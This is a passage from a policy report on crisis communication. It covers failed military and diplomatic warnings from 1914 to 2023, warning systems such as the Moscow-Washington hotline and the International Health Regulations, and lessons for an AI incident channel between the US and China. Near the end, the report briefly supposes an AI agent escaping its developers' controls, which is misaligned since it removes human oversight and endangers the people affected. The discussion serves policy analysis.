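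The alert shaped what the sailors thought they saw and heard. They mistook false radar returns in bad weather for boats, and the noise of their own ships' hard turns for torpedoes. Within an hour of the end of the action, Captain John Herrick, the patrol's commander, radioed that it left "many doubts" and suggested searching for wreckage in the morning. Johnson approved air strikes less than three hours after the firing stopped.

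Officials in Washington still wanted proof, and that afternoon an NSA translation seemed to supply it. It had a North Vietnamese unit reporting that it had "sacrificed two ships". McNamara and the military chiefs relied on five pieces of evidence for an attack, and two came from this translation. Hanyok found that the translation joined two separate messages into one, and that the listening post had originally translated the crucial words as "two comrades". The timing was wrong as well. A clerk needed time to write and encrypt the message, so its author must have composed it at about the moment the destroyers opened fire, too early to report on the result. One NSA linguist remembered the decision to link the message to that night's events as a kind of coin toss.

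American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese naval bases on 5 August. Two days later Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, which Johnson used as his authority for the war that followed. More than half a million American service members were in the region at the war's height.

Historians now widely accept that the second attack never happened. Louis Giles, the NSA's director of policy, wrote a rebuttal of other parts of Hanyok's NSA study, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), but even he found the case against an attack convincing. Hanyok calculates that the agency kept nearly 90 percent of the relevant intercepts out of its summaries, which helped the error survive. He thinks officials set out to support the Navy's claim and passed on what fitted it, rather than conspiring to invent an attack. Doubters at the CIA and the Pentagon also kept quiet, partly because Johnson "did not like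 to deal with uncertainties," as Ray Cline, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, recalled.

It is also uncertain how much of the war to blame on the misreading. Johnson was running for re-election against a hawk and may have been looking for an occasion to go to Congress, so he might well have found another. But Hanyok finds it hard to imagine Johnson ordering the air strikes without the intercepts.

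A hotline to Hanoi would probably not have prevented the American air strikes of August 1964. North Vietnam denied the second attack, but a guilty government would have denied it too. The United States also had something to hide. South Vietnamese commandos, following an American plan, had shelled the North Vietnamese coast on the night of 3 August and were at sea again on 4 August. Hanoi assumed that the destroyers were part of these raids, an assumption the Johnson administration had not expected. Washington could hardly have explained what the destroyers were doing there without discussing the raids. The United States already had information in its own files that should have stopped the air strikes.

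### Able Archer, November 1983

Relations between Washington and Moscow were very bad by the autumn of 1983. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. From 7 to 11 November, NATO staffs held Able Archer 83, an exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in wartime. It was one of a series, but according to the National Security Archive (2013) it had at least four new elements, including an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers in 170 flights under radio silence.

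Some Soviet forces reacted as if the exercise might be cover for an attack. The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare* reports that crews moved nuclear weapons from storage to forward positions, reconnaissance flights over NATO territory increased sharply, and commanders raised alert levels until the exercise ended. The CIA regarded an alert of air-defence brigades as an ordinary response to a NATO exercise.

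In this case, NATO governments sent no reassurance because few of their officials thought that anyone needed it, and Soviet leaders did not ask for any. The episode did not escalate. Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Germany, noticed the Soviet activity and decided not to raise his own forces' alert. He did not know that the Soviet side might be frightened, so his restraint was partly luck.

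Accounts differ on how frightened Soviet leaders were during the 1983 war scare. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews intelligence for the White House, reported on the episode after reading hundreds of documents and holding more than 75 interviews (National Security Archive). The board concluded that Washington might have inadvertently put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" (National Security Archive, *Able Archer and Soviet War Scare, 1983*). Soviet papers published by the National Security Archive (2018), including a speech by the former KGB chairman Yuri Andropov, support the view that senior figures feared, "to varying degrees", a first strike under cover of the exercises.

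Other historians are unconvinced. Simon Miles's *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) draws on archives from the former Soviet bloc and argues that the bloc's intelligence services understood Able Archer to be an exercise. The historian Mark Kramer reached a similar conclusion. In 1984 the CIA also judged that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The military measures do not settle the question, because a frightened government and a merely careful one would both have taken them, then relaxed when the exercise ended. Much of the board's section on the exercise is still secret, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*.

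It seems safe to say that Soviet leaders worried about an attack in 1983, and that some of their forces took precautions during NATO's Able Archer exercise that November. The evidence that the Soviet Union nearly struck first is weak.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian early-warning radar detected it. In its first minutes of flight, the rocket looked something like a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind Russian radar before a larger attack.

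Norway had told Russia and other countries weeks earlier that a launch was coming, but the officials in Moscow who received the notice did not pass it to the radar crews. The alarm went up the chain of command to President Boris Yeltsin. He said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, referring to the portable terminal through which he could authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes the Russians could see that the rocket was heading away from them. It came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

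The launch, the notice and the alarm are undisputed, but there is disagreement about how serious the alarm was. Popular accounts of a president minutes from ordering a nuclear strike rest largely on interviews and on later statements by Russian officials. Sceptics point out that Russian satellites had detected no missiles rising from the United States, that relations were fairly friendly, and that such a system is supposed to involve consulting the president. A war would also have been unlikely to start with a single rocket. The case is better evidence about notices than about how close the world came to disaster, because it shows that a correct message delivered weeks early can still fail to reach the people watching the screens.

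### Flight PS752, January 2020

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for an American drone strike that had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iranian air-defence crews expected the Americans to hit back, but the government left the civilian airspace open. A few hours later a Ukrainian airliner took off from Tehran for Kyiv, and an Iranian unit hit it with two missiles, killing all 176 people on board.

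In its investigation, Iran's civil aviation authority blamed a series of errors. The crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar, so an aircraft climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator took it for a hostile target and tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. His orders required approval before firing, but he fired without it less than a minute after detecting the plane.

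That week, Washington and Tehran were exchanging messages through the Swiss embassy, which represents American interests in Iran, and neither country struck the other again. But this channel could not help a missile crew who could not reach their own headquarters. Civilian controllers in Tehran had cleared the flight and knew what the plane was.

Iran denied for three days that it had shot the airliner down, then called the shooting a human error. A Canadian government team that reviewed the evidence in 2021 found no sign that Iranian officials had planned it, but thought that Iran's account did not explain why its commanders had accepted such risks. An Ontario judge ruled the same year, in a case that Iran did not contest, that the shooting was probably intentional. The cause of the crash is certain, but the account of what happened inside the missile unit comes mainly from Iran.

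### The BrahMos missile, March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile during maintenance. It crashed in Pakistan near Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the border. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's air force had tracked the missile but could not tell from radar what it carried or whether the launch was deliberate.

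India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their directors of military operations for decades. Officers use it regularly to deal with firing along the disputed border in Kashmir, and in 2021 the two directors agreed to renew a ceasefire there. India doesn't appear to have used the hotline to report the missile, and there is no public sign that Pakistan used it to ask. Pakistan's military made the incident public on 10 March, and India admitted the accident in a press statement on 11 March.

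India's written agreements with Pakistan also did not clearly require a call, so an officer in Delhi could have argued for staying silent. Since 2005 the two countries have given each other notice of ballistic missile tests, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile and this launch was not a test. A 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, but India describes the BrahMos as conventionally armed.

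Pakistan protested and asked for a joint investigation, and India dismissed three air force officers that August. Bloomberg reported at the time that Pakistan had prepared to fire back a similar missile but held off because its first assessment suggested that something had gone wrong. Neither government has released records confirming this. If the report is accurate, Pakistan worked out for itself what India could have told it by phone. Relations between the two countries were also fairly calm that spring, and during a crisis Pakistan would have found it much harder to interpret two days of Indian silence as embarrassment.

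### July 1914

Ambassadors, ministers and monarchs across Europe exchanged many telegrams in the ten days after 23 July 1914, when Austria-Hungary gave Serbia an ultimatum with 48 hours to reply. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbian officials for the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne. The German emperor, Wilhelm II, and the Russian tsar, Nicholas II, were cousins and wrote to each other directly in English. On the evening of 29 July, one of Wilhelm's telegrams persuaded Nicholas to cancel a general mobilisation. Nicholas's ministers and generals persuaded him to order it again the next day, and Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August.

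Some messages arrived late or altered. On 28 July 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm II decided that Serbia's reply had removed any reason for war, and proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade and stop there. His chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, waited until the evening to send the proposal to Vienna, and softened it. Two days later Bethmann urged Vienna to negotiate while the head of the German army, Helmuth von Moltke, urged it to mobilise. The Austrian foreign minister reportedly asked which of them was in charge in Berlin.

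The governments' aims were a larger obstacle. Austria-Hungary's leaders had decided on a war with Serbia before they sent the ultimatum, and Germany had promised to support them. Russia would not abandon Serbia. A clearer telegram could not have changed these aims, and the generals' timetables made each day of talks seem like lost time. Faster communication may have made the crisis worse. The historian Stephen Kern argues that the telegraph sped it up beyond what diplomats used to slower exchanges could manage.

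Historians have more documents on the July Crisis of 1914 than on any other crisis in this section, but they still disagree about its causes. The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders deliberately risked a European war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility more widely. Neither explanation supports the idea that one more message would have kept the peace.

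### Sorting the failures

| Case | What went wrong with the message | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev's letter, 1962 | Late: more than eleven hours from the embassy to the White House | No known escalation |
| Stray U-2, 1962 | Late: the Air Force did not tell the defence secretary | Fighters on both sides took off; escalation feared |
| Submarine B-59, 1962 | Probably lost between Moscow and the submarine | Escalation feared; accounts conflict |
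| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | Misread by American analysts | Air strikes and a congressional resolution |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Never sent | Soviet precautions; historians dispute the danger |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Lost between officials in Moscow and the radar crews | A short alert; the danger is disputed |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | Lost between the missile unit and its command | 176 deaths, but no fighting between states |
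| BrahMos missile, 2022 | Not sent for two days | A diplomatic protest |
| July 1914 | Mostly delivered | War |

The Gulf of Tonkin is the only case here in which one state attacked another because of a failed message. The shooting down of PS752 killed everyone on board but did not widen the conflict between Iran and the United States. The crisis of 1914 escalated into a world war, but bad communication was at most a small part of the cause. In the remaining cases, people feared escalation, either at the time or when they learned of the events years later, but it did not happen.

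Six of the nine messages failed inside a single government or its armed forces. A direct line between capitals would have sped up Khrushchev's letter, but it would not have got word of the U-2 to McNamara, corrected the NSA's translation, or delivered the Norwegian notice to a radar operator. Those failures called for better communication between the person who had the information and a colleague on the same side.

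Nobody can tell from such a list how often warnings fail. Failures that nearly end in disaster attract inquiries and, later, historians. When a duty officer calls a counterpart and explains a stray aircraft, the only record may be a logbook entry that nobody ever declassifies. A count of famous crises therefore makes channels look worse than they are. Some failures are also missing, because governments prefer to hide them. The Kennedy administration kept the U-2 flight as quiet as it could, and the Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the story of B-59 for almost forty years.

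## Warning systems that states built and used

Since 1963, governments have built several permanent systems for reporting accidents and explaining alarming military movements to one another. They reserved some of these for emergencies, and there are few public records of their use. The best-documented systems mostly carry routine messages.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

Before 1963 the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent cables by handing them to a telegraph messenger. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled praying that the man would not stop "to chat on the way with some girl", as Ruhl recounts. On 20 June 1963 American and Soviet diplomats signed a memorandum setting up a direct link. Each government promised to keep its own end working continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, though the memorandum did not oblige leaders to reply (Federation of American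 Scientists, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 1963). The promise of prompt delivery addressed the kind of delay that had held up Khrushchev's letter during the Cuban missile crisis.

The link opened that August with teleprinters at each end, not the red telephone shown in films. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, and translators at the receiving end worked from the printed text. Officials preferred text because a live interpreter can make mistakes, a tone of voice can mislead, and a leader on the telephone has to answer at once. Text also gave both sides the same record. Operators took turns testing the line every hour with passages that had no political meaning, such as extracts from Shakespeare or Chekhov.

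The United States wanted to reserve the hotline for military crises that moved too fast for normal diplomacy, and feared that other uses would make it less effective (FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*). The first such crisis was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message on the first morning. McNamara later recalled that the line ended in the Pentagon and that staff had to arrange a connection to the White House.

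The two leaders exchanged about 20 messages that week. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, killing 34 of its crew, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. President Johnson told Kosygin that the Israelis had apparently hit it in error and that the aircraft were going to investigate. Just over an hour later, Kosygin replied that he had passed this on to Egypt's president. This is the clearest documented case of a leader using the hotline to explain a military move before the other side could misinterpret it.

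Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to Syria. In October 1973, during another Arab-Israeli war, the leaders used the line again to argue about a broken ceasefire. But when Washington put its forces on a higher alert that week, it did not use the line to explain why, because American officials wanted the alert to worry Moscow and an explanation would have made it less worrying.

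Engineers added satellite circuits to the Washington-Moscow hotline in 1978 and fax machines in 1986, which let leaders send maps. An offshoot of the hotline still connected the two capitals in late 2025, according to The Watch's *U.S., China seek direct military communications to 'deconflict and de-escalate'* (2025). The hotline's benefit is hard to judge. Ruhl points out that most crisis messages remain classified and that nobody can observe how events would have gone without it.

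### A duty to report nuclear accidents

The hotline let leaders explain an accident but did not require them to. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement requiring each to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. The side that owns the weapon must try to make it safe. Each must also report unidentified objects detected by its missile-warning systems, and interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Urgent messages go over the hotline. A worried government may ask for information, but the agreement sets no deadline for an answer.

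There is little public evidence that either side notified the other of false alarms. On 9 November 1979, American air-defence computers showed a large Soviet attack because a training program had got into the live system. After the story reached the newspapers, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter to complain. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) recounts how, in September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches that had not happened, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to escalate the alert. The public learned of the incident only years later.

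Neither government clearly broke the agreement, since each could argue that its officers had found the error within minutes and that no risk of war remained. Any reporting threshold (the level of seriousness at which a state must send a warning) has this weakness if it depends on the sender's own judgement, because the officials who decide whether to report an incident are often the ones it would embarrass.

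A better case came in October 1986, when an explosion crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda. Moscow told Washington the next day, before the submarine sank, and said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. The US Navy would have noticed a burning submarine anyway, and Soviet leaders, still recovering from the disgrace of Chernobyl, were a week away from a summit.

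### Rules for ships that meet at sea

For much of the 1960s, American and Soviet warship crews harassed each other by aiming weapons, firing flares and blinding the other side with searchlights. One Soviet destroyer collided with the American destroyer *Walker* on 10 May 1967, and another hit it the next day. Gerald Ford, then a leading congressman, wanted the government to consider letting the Navy open fire in such cases. The Johnson administration proposed talks instead, and Moscow accepted two and a half years later, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996).

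Naval staffs did most of the negotiating for the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, in two sessions of nine days each, according to the reference entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The agreement requires ships to keep clear of each other and not to disrupt the other side's formations. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, or shine lights at the other ship's bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger shipping or aircraft.

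Captains must also signal what they are about to do, using international codes and special signals that the two navies worked out in the first year. If something goes wrong, each navy passes the details to the other country's naval attaché in its own capital. The agreement sets no time limit for a reply, whereas the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, gives a state 48 hours to answer questions about unusual military activity (Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*).

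Once a year, admirals from the two navies meet to go over their complaints. At the first review, in 1973, the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. John Weinel, who led the American delegation, falsely told his furious counterpart that the Americans were still searching it. The Soviet admiral believed him and praised his honesty for the rest of the visit (Winkler 2016, *Trust Began with a Lie*).

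The navies kept these meetings private, and American officers marked the papers for US and Soviet eyes only. At one review in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that a pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. The historian David Winkler, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, doubts that a Chinese admiral would say the same today about an encounter if the Pentagon had already released video of it.

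The reviews also continued when relations were very bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans complained of repeated violations against one of their ships, the *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in May. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The 1985 meeting took place six months late, after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 ended most regular contact between the navies, but they still held the review in 2016 (Stars and Stripes 2016) and met in Moscow as late as May 2021 (U.S. Navy 2021, *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations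 in Moscow*).

Incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement, according to Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012), which takes the figures from a 2009 article by a retired American admiral. The figures are hard to interpret without knowing what counted as an incident or how often the ships met. McKinney, reviewing Winkler's book *Incidents at Sea* (2019), reports that the number and severity of incidents fell sharply, but complains that Winkler used almost no Russian sources.

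The agreement may not have caused all of the fall. Relations were improving in 1972, and American involvement in Vietnam was ending. The Soviet Navy had its own reasons for restraint. It had put officers in their early thirties in command of new missile ships, and a Soviet captain told an American negotiator that his superiors worried about their judgement. Dealing with the Americans as equals also gave Soviet admirals prestige at home. The historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement merely changed the form of the confrontation.

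The individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. After the loss of the Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The harassment stopped after the Americans protested through the agreement's channel. Relations were so hostile at the time that détente cannot explain why it stopped.

The rules also have gaps. They cover the high seas, so they did not clearly apply in February 1988, when Soviet ships rammed two American warships that were asserting a right of passage close to Crimea. At that summer's review, a Soviet admiral called such voyages needlessly provocative. The American delegate, Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that Washington back off. Rules also cannot stop a government that wants to intimidate. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft flew very low over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* while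 the agreement was still in force.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983 a group led by US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed a pair of centres where American and Soviet staff would watch for nuclear incidents around the clock, discuss doctrine and help manage crises. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers with a narrower role, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. These would mainly pass on the messages that arms agreements required. Gottemoeller and Zhukov report that the Soviet side insisted on limiting the centres to nuclear matters, although both countries later gave them other work.

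The American centre runs three eight-hour shifts a day. The 1987 agreement requires it to have a Russian-speaking officer on duty at all times, and staff follow written procedures (State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*). They test the line to Moscow every two hours. Most messages follow a fixed format. Before a ballistic missile test, for example, the sender gives the planned date and the launch and landing areas. Because officials have agreed on the format in advance, the duty officer does not need a minister's permission each time.

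The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first year. In 2022, while Russia was fighting in Ukraine, it sent 1,182 notifications under New START, the treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and received 891. That year it handled only 12 messages in the "service and miscellaneous" category, which covers anything outside a treaty.

Routine contact between the US and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres proved useful on 11 September 2001, when the United States raised its forces to the same alert level that had alarmed Moscow in 1973. The attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military link, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the US centre to tell Russia the new alert level and added, "This is not directed at Russia". The centre's operators had been exchanging test messages with their Russian counterparts all day.

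Nobody can show that this message prevented a crisis. Relations were fairly good, Russians could see the attacks on television, and Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush. Rose Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who think highly of the centres, concede that little public evidence links the centres to the absence of accidental escalation. Gottemoeller is a former American arms-control official, so she is not a neutral judge.

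Most of the notifications sent through the system have stopped. Russia suspended New START in February 2023. The United States kept sending notices voluntarily until June, but this did not bring Russia back. Officials told TIME that year that Russian notifications would probably fall below 10 percent of their 2019 level. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. On the same day, the two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts suspended since 2021, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026).

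Operators kept testing the line after the suspension, and both governments said they would keep exchanging missile launch notices under a separate 1988 agreement. Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, found the American centre still operating around the clock. A line that carries few messages is much better than no line, though the staff lose some of the everyday practice that made it useful in 2001.

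The centres also handle cyber incidents, which are closer to AI, under a 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to use the link for them. The American centre handled fewer than 20 cyber notifications a year between 2017 and 2022, including those to other European governments. American newspapers reported that the Obama administration used the link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. The link was meant to prevent misunderstandings, but this message was an accusation, which Russia denied.

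### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. The first reports to Moscow were reassuring. A government commission arrived that evening. About 36 hours after the explosion, buses began evacuating the nearly 50,000 residents of Pripyat, the town beside the plant, but the Soviet government had still not told any other country about the accident.

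On the morning of 28 April, a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres from Chernobyl. Managers feared a leak and sent most of the staff home. Then other Swedish stations reported similar readings, and the wind direction suggested the source was in the Soviet Union. Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked several agencies whether there had been an accident, and Soviet officials said they knew of none. At 9 p.m. Moscow time, nearly 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Soviet television announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl.

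The statement gave neighbouring governments almost no information they could act on. Poland, a Soviet ally, had learned of the radioactive cloud from its own monitoring stations. On 29 April it began handing out iodine, which protects the thyroid gland but works best when taken before exposure or within hours of it. The same day, Soviet diplomats asked Swedish and West German experts how to put out burning graphite. Crowds marched in Kyiv's May Day parade as usual. Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the disaster until 14 May.

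The early Soviet silence about Chernobyl was due partly to secrecy and partly to bad information, because local managers had at first told Moscow that the reactor was intact. By 28 April 1986 the leadership knew enough to debate how much to say. Soviet scientists were much franker at a meeting in Vienna that August, and in September governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

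Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state must notify the countries at risk "forthwith" of an accident that could spread radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety, though there is no penalty for failing to do so. It can notify them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body. The first message gives the time, place and nature of the accident. Later ones add the likely cause, the weather, radiation measurements and the steps taken to protect people. Each state names a contact point, and the notifying state must answer requests for more information promptly, as far as it reasonably can.

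Japan was in touch with the IAEA within hours of the tsunami that struck the Fukushima plant in March 2011, but South Korea complained the following month that Japan had not warned it before releasing contaminated water into the sea. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and no country reported a release. A large group of scientists led by Olivier Masson later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm health, so the state responsible may not have had a duty to report the release.

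### SARS, Covid-19 and the 24-hour rule

The earliest known patient with SARS, a severe lung disease caused by a new coronavirus, fell ill in southern China in November 2002. At the time, international rules required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the outbreak in February 2003, after rumours had spread abroad, and described it as under control. Ten days later an infected doctor stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. SARS killed 774 people. In April China dismissed its health minister after a retired army doctor revealed that officials were hiding cases in Beijing.

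Governments revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, and the new version took effect in 2007. It replaced the list of three diseases with a test that asks whether an event could seriously affect public health, is unusual, could spread abroad, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, officials must notify the WHO. They have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 hours to send the notice. They must report a few diseases, including SARS, in every case.

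The WHO can act on news reports or tips without waiting for a government to come forward, and a government must answer its questions, or at least acknowledge them, within 24 hours. The WHO used these powers at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its China office found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority, and an international disease-alert service also picked up the story. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January 2020. China replied on 3 January, later than the rules allow, with a report of 44 cases.

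The next steps were slower. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but the sequence became public only on 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it. Chinese officials did not confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its advisers had split over whether to do so. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 called February a lost month because many governments waited to see what would happen despite the warning.

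Reporting promptly can also hurt the country that reports. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the virus, and the government told the WHO at once. Within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The Regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions but give the WHO no power to stop them, so governments have a reason to hesitate before reporting the next outbreak.

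### What AI incidents would strain

| System | Who tells whom | When | Duty to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Leader to leader | At the sender's choice | None |
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | Government to government | Immediately | No deadline |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Captain to captain, then through attachés | Signals before manoeuvres; reports afterwards | No deadline; annual review |
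| Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Duty officer to duty officer | Set by each treaty; at least 24 hours before a missile launch | Set by each treaty |
| Nuclear accident Convention, 1986 | Government to states at risk and the IAEA | "Forthwith" | Promptly, where practicable |
| Health Regulations, 2005 | Health officials to the WHO | Within 24 hours of assessment | Within 24 hours |

A strict deadline did not guarantee a prompt message. China missed a 24-hour limit in 2020, while the Incidents at Sea agreement has worked fairly well without a deadline for complaints. The most heavily used systems had regular business. The Risk Reduction Centers exchanged treaty notices, and the navies prepared for an annual meeting. AI incidents would not create regular business of this kind. Test messages would keep a line working, but duty officers would not learn from them how to tell a minor software fault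 from the start of a disaster.

These systems covered narrow subjects and used simple forms. A missile notice could name a launch area, and a radiation report could use units that Swedish and Soviet physicists both understood. AI incidents have no agreed scale of seriousness, and engineers may not know the cause of one for weeks. The same general-purpose model may also be running in hospitals, banks and military offices, so the sender of a warning may not know which foreign ministry or agency to alert. The International Health Regulations are probably a better guide for AI than the naval rules, because their four questions work for a disease that nobody has seen before.

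Naval officers could also settle complaints because they shared a profession and commanded the ships involved. Pedrozo notes that the Incidents at Sea agreement binds only naval and air forces, so it would not cover the civilian ships responsible for most Chinese harassment of American vessels in the years he studied. A line between two governments' duty officers would likewise leave out the company engineers who had seen an AI agent's logs.

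None of these systems required a government to accept blame when it reported a launch, a leak or an outbreak. The Soviet admiral who admitted his pilot's mistake did so voluntarily and in private. An AI notice could use equally neutral wording, but the facts in it may be more sensitive. Rivals can see on radar where a test missile lands, but a notice explaining how an AI agent escaped its controls would reveal something that radar cannot show.

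In the older cases, it was also easier for outsiders to detect an emergency that a state had not reported. Swedish instruments detected the Chernobyl accident within three days, and the WHO first learned of the Wuhan outbreak from a website. A dangerous failure inside an AI laboratory may leave no trace abroad, and the laboratory's government could deny it for much longer.

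## Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing, and the AI channel agreed in 2026

The United States and China have had direct lines for emergencies since 1998, but Chinese officials have declined to answer in most of the serious crises since then. The AI channel agreed in 2026 will connect the same two governments. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists many agreements on crisis communication but very few occasions when one worked as American officials had hoped. Freeman and McFarland, both American scholars of Chinese foreign policy, draw on Chinese experts' writing to explain why the calls went unanswered.

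### The lines before 2026

Washington and Beijing have often negotiated a new communication channel after a crisis. In 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups. Talks on a leaders' hotline began afterwards. In January 1998 their defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which officers from both sides meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. The two foreign ministers announced the hotline that April. Unlike the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, the maritime agreement sets no rules for ships' captains.

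American defence officials proposed a military hotline in the early 2000s, and China agreed to one, the Defense Telephone Link, in February 2008. In 2014 the two sides added two non-binding memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and one on how ships and aircraft should behave when they meet. They chose to send the notices over the Defense Telephone Link and added video to it in 2015. A hotline on cybercrime followed in 2016, and a working group on crisis communications in 2020.

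Karson and Koh report that calls on the Defense Telephone Link require 48 hours' notice. This requirement explains few of the failures below, because in most of them the Chinese side did not want to talk at all.

### What happened when Americans called

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said that its targeters had used faulty maps and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. President Bill Clinton apologised publicly and tried to phone President Jiang Zemin, who refused the call for several days. China also suspended military contacts.

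The Belgrade bombing is the closest real case to the hospital example, since one government had an embarrassing explanation and the injured government would not listen to it. The explanation did reach Beijing by other routes. In June, the American diplomat Thomas Pickering gave Chinese officials a detailed account of the error, and they told him it was unconvincing. An earlier call would have delivered the same explanation, but there is little reason to think Jiang would have believed it.

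On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan with its crew of 24. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, called the Chinese foreign ministry, which took 12 hours to answer. Each government blamed the other's pilot. China released the crew after 11 days, once Washington had written that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the plane's landing without permission.

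When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China fired missiles into the surrounding seas. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and the top US general, Mark Milley, could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Beijing then cancelled several sets of military talks, including the maritime meetings that had begun in 1998. Freeman and McFarland report that American officials felt they were watching two trains on a collision path, while each government believed it was within its rights. A phone call could have helped the two governments set limits to the confrontation, but neither had mistaken an accident for an attack or made any other factual error that a call could correct.

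In February 2023 a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, and an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, over the Defense Telephone Link. Wei refused, and his ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The Americans had thought the line existed for this kind of incident.

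China's foreign ministry had already expressed regret in public and said that the balloon was a civilian weather balloon that had blown off course. The Pentagon called it a surveillance balloon, but concluded months later that it had not collected intelligence while crossing the United States. American officials also came to suspect that wind had carried it off its planned route. China's explanation may therefore have been partly true, but China, which could have supplied evidence for it, refused the call.

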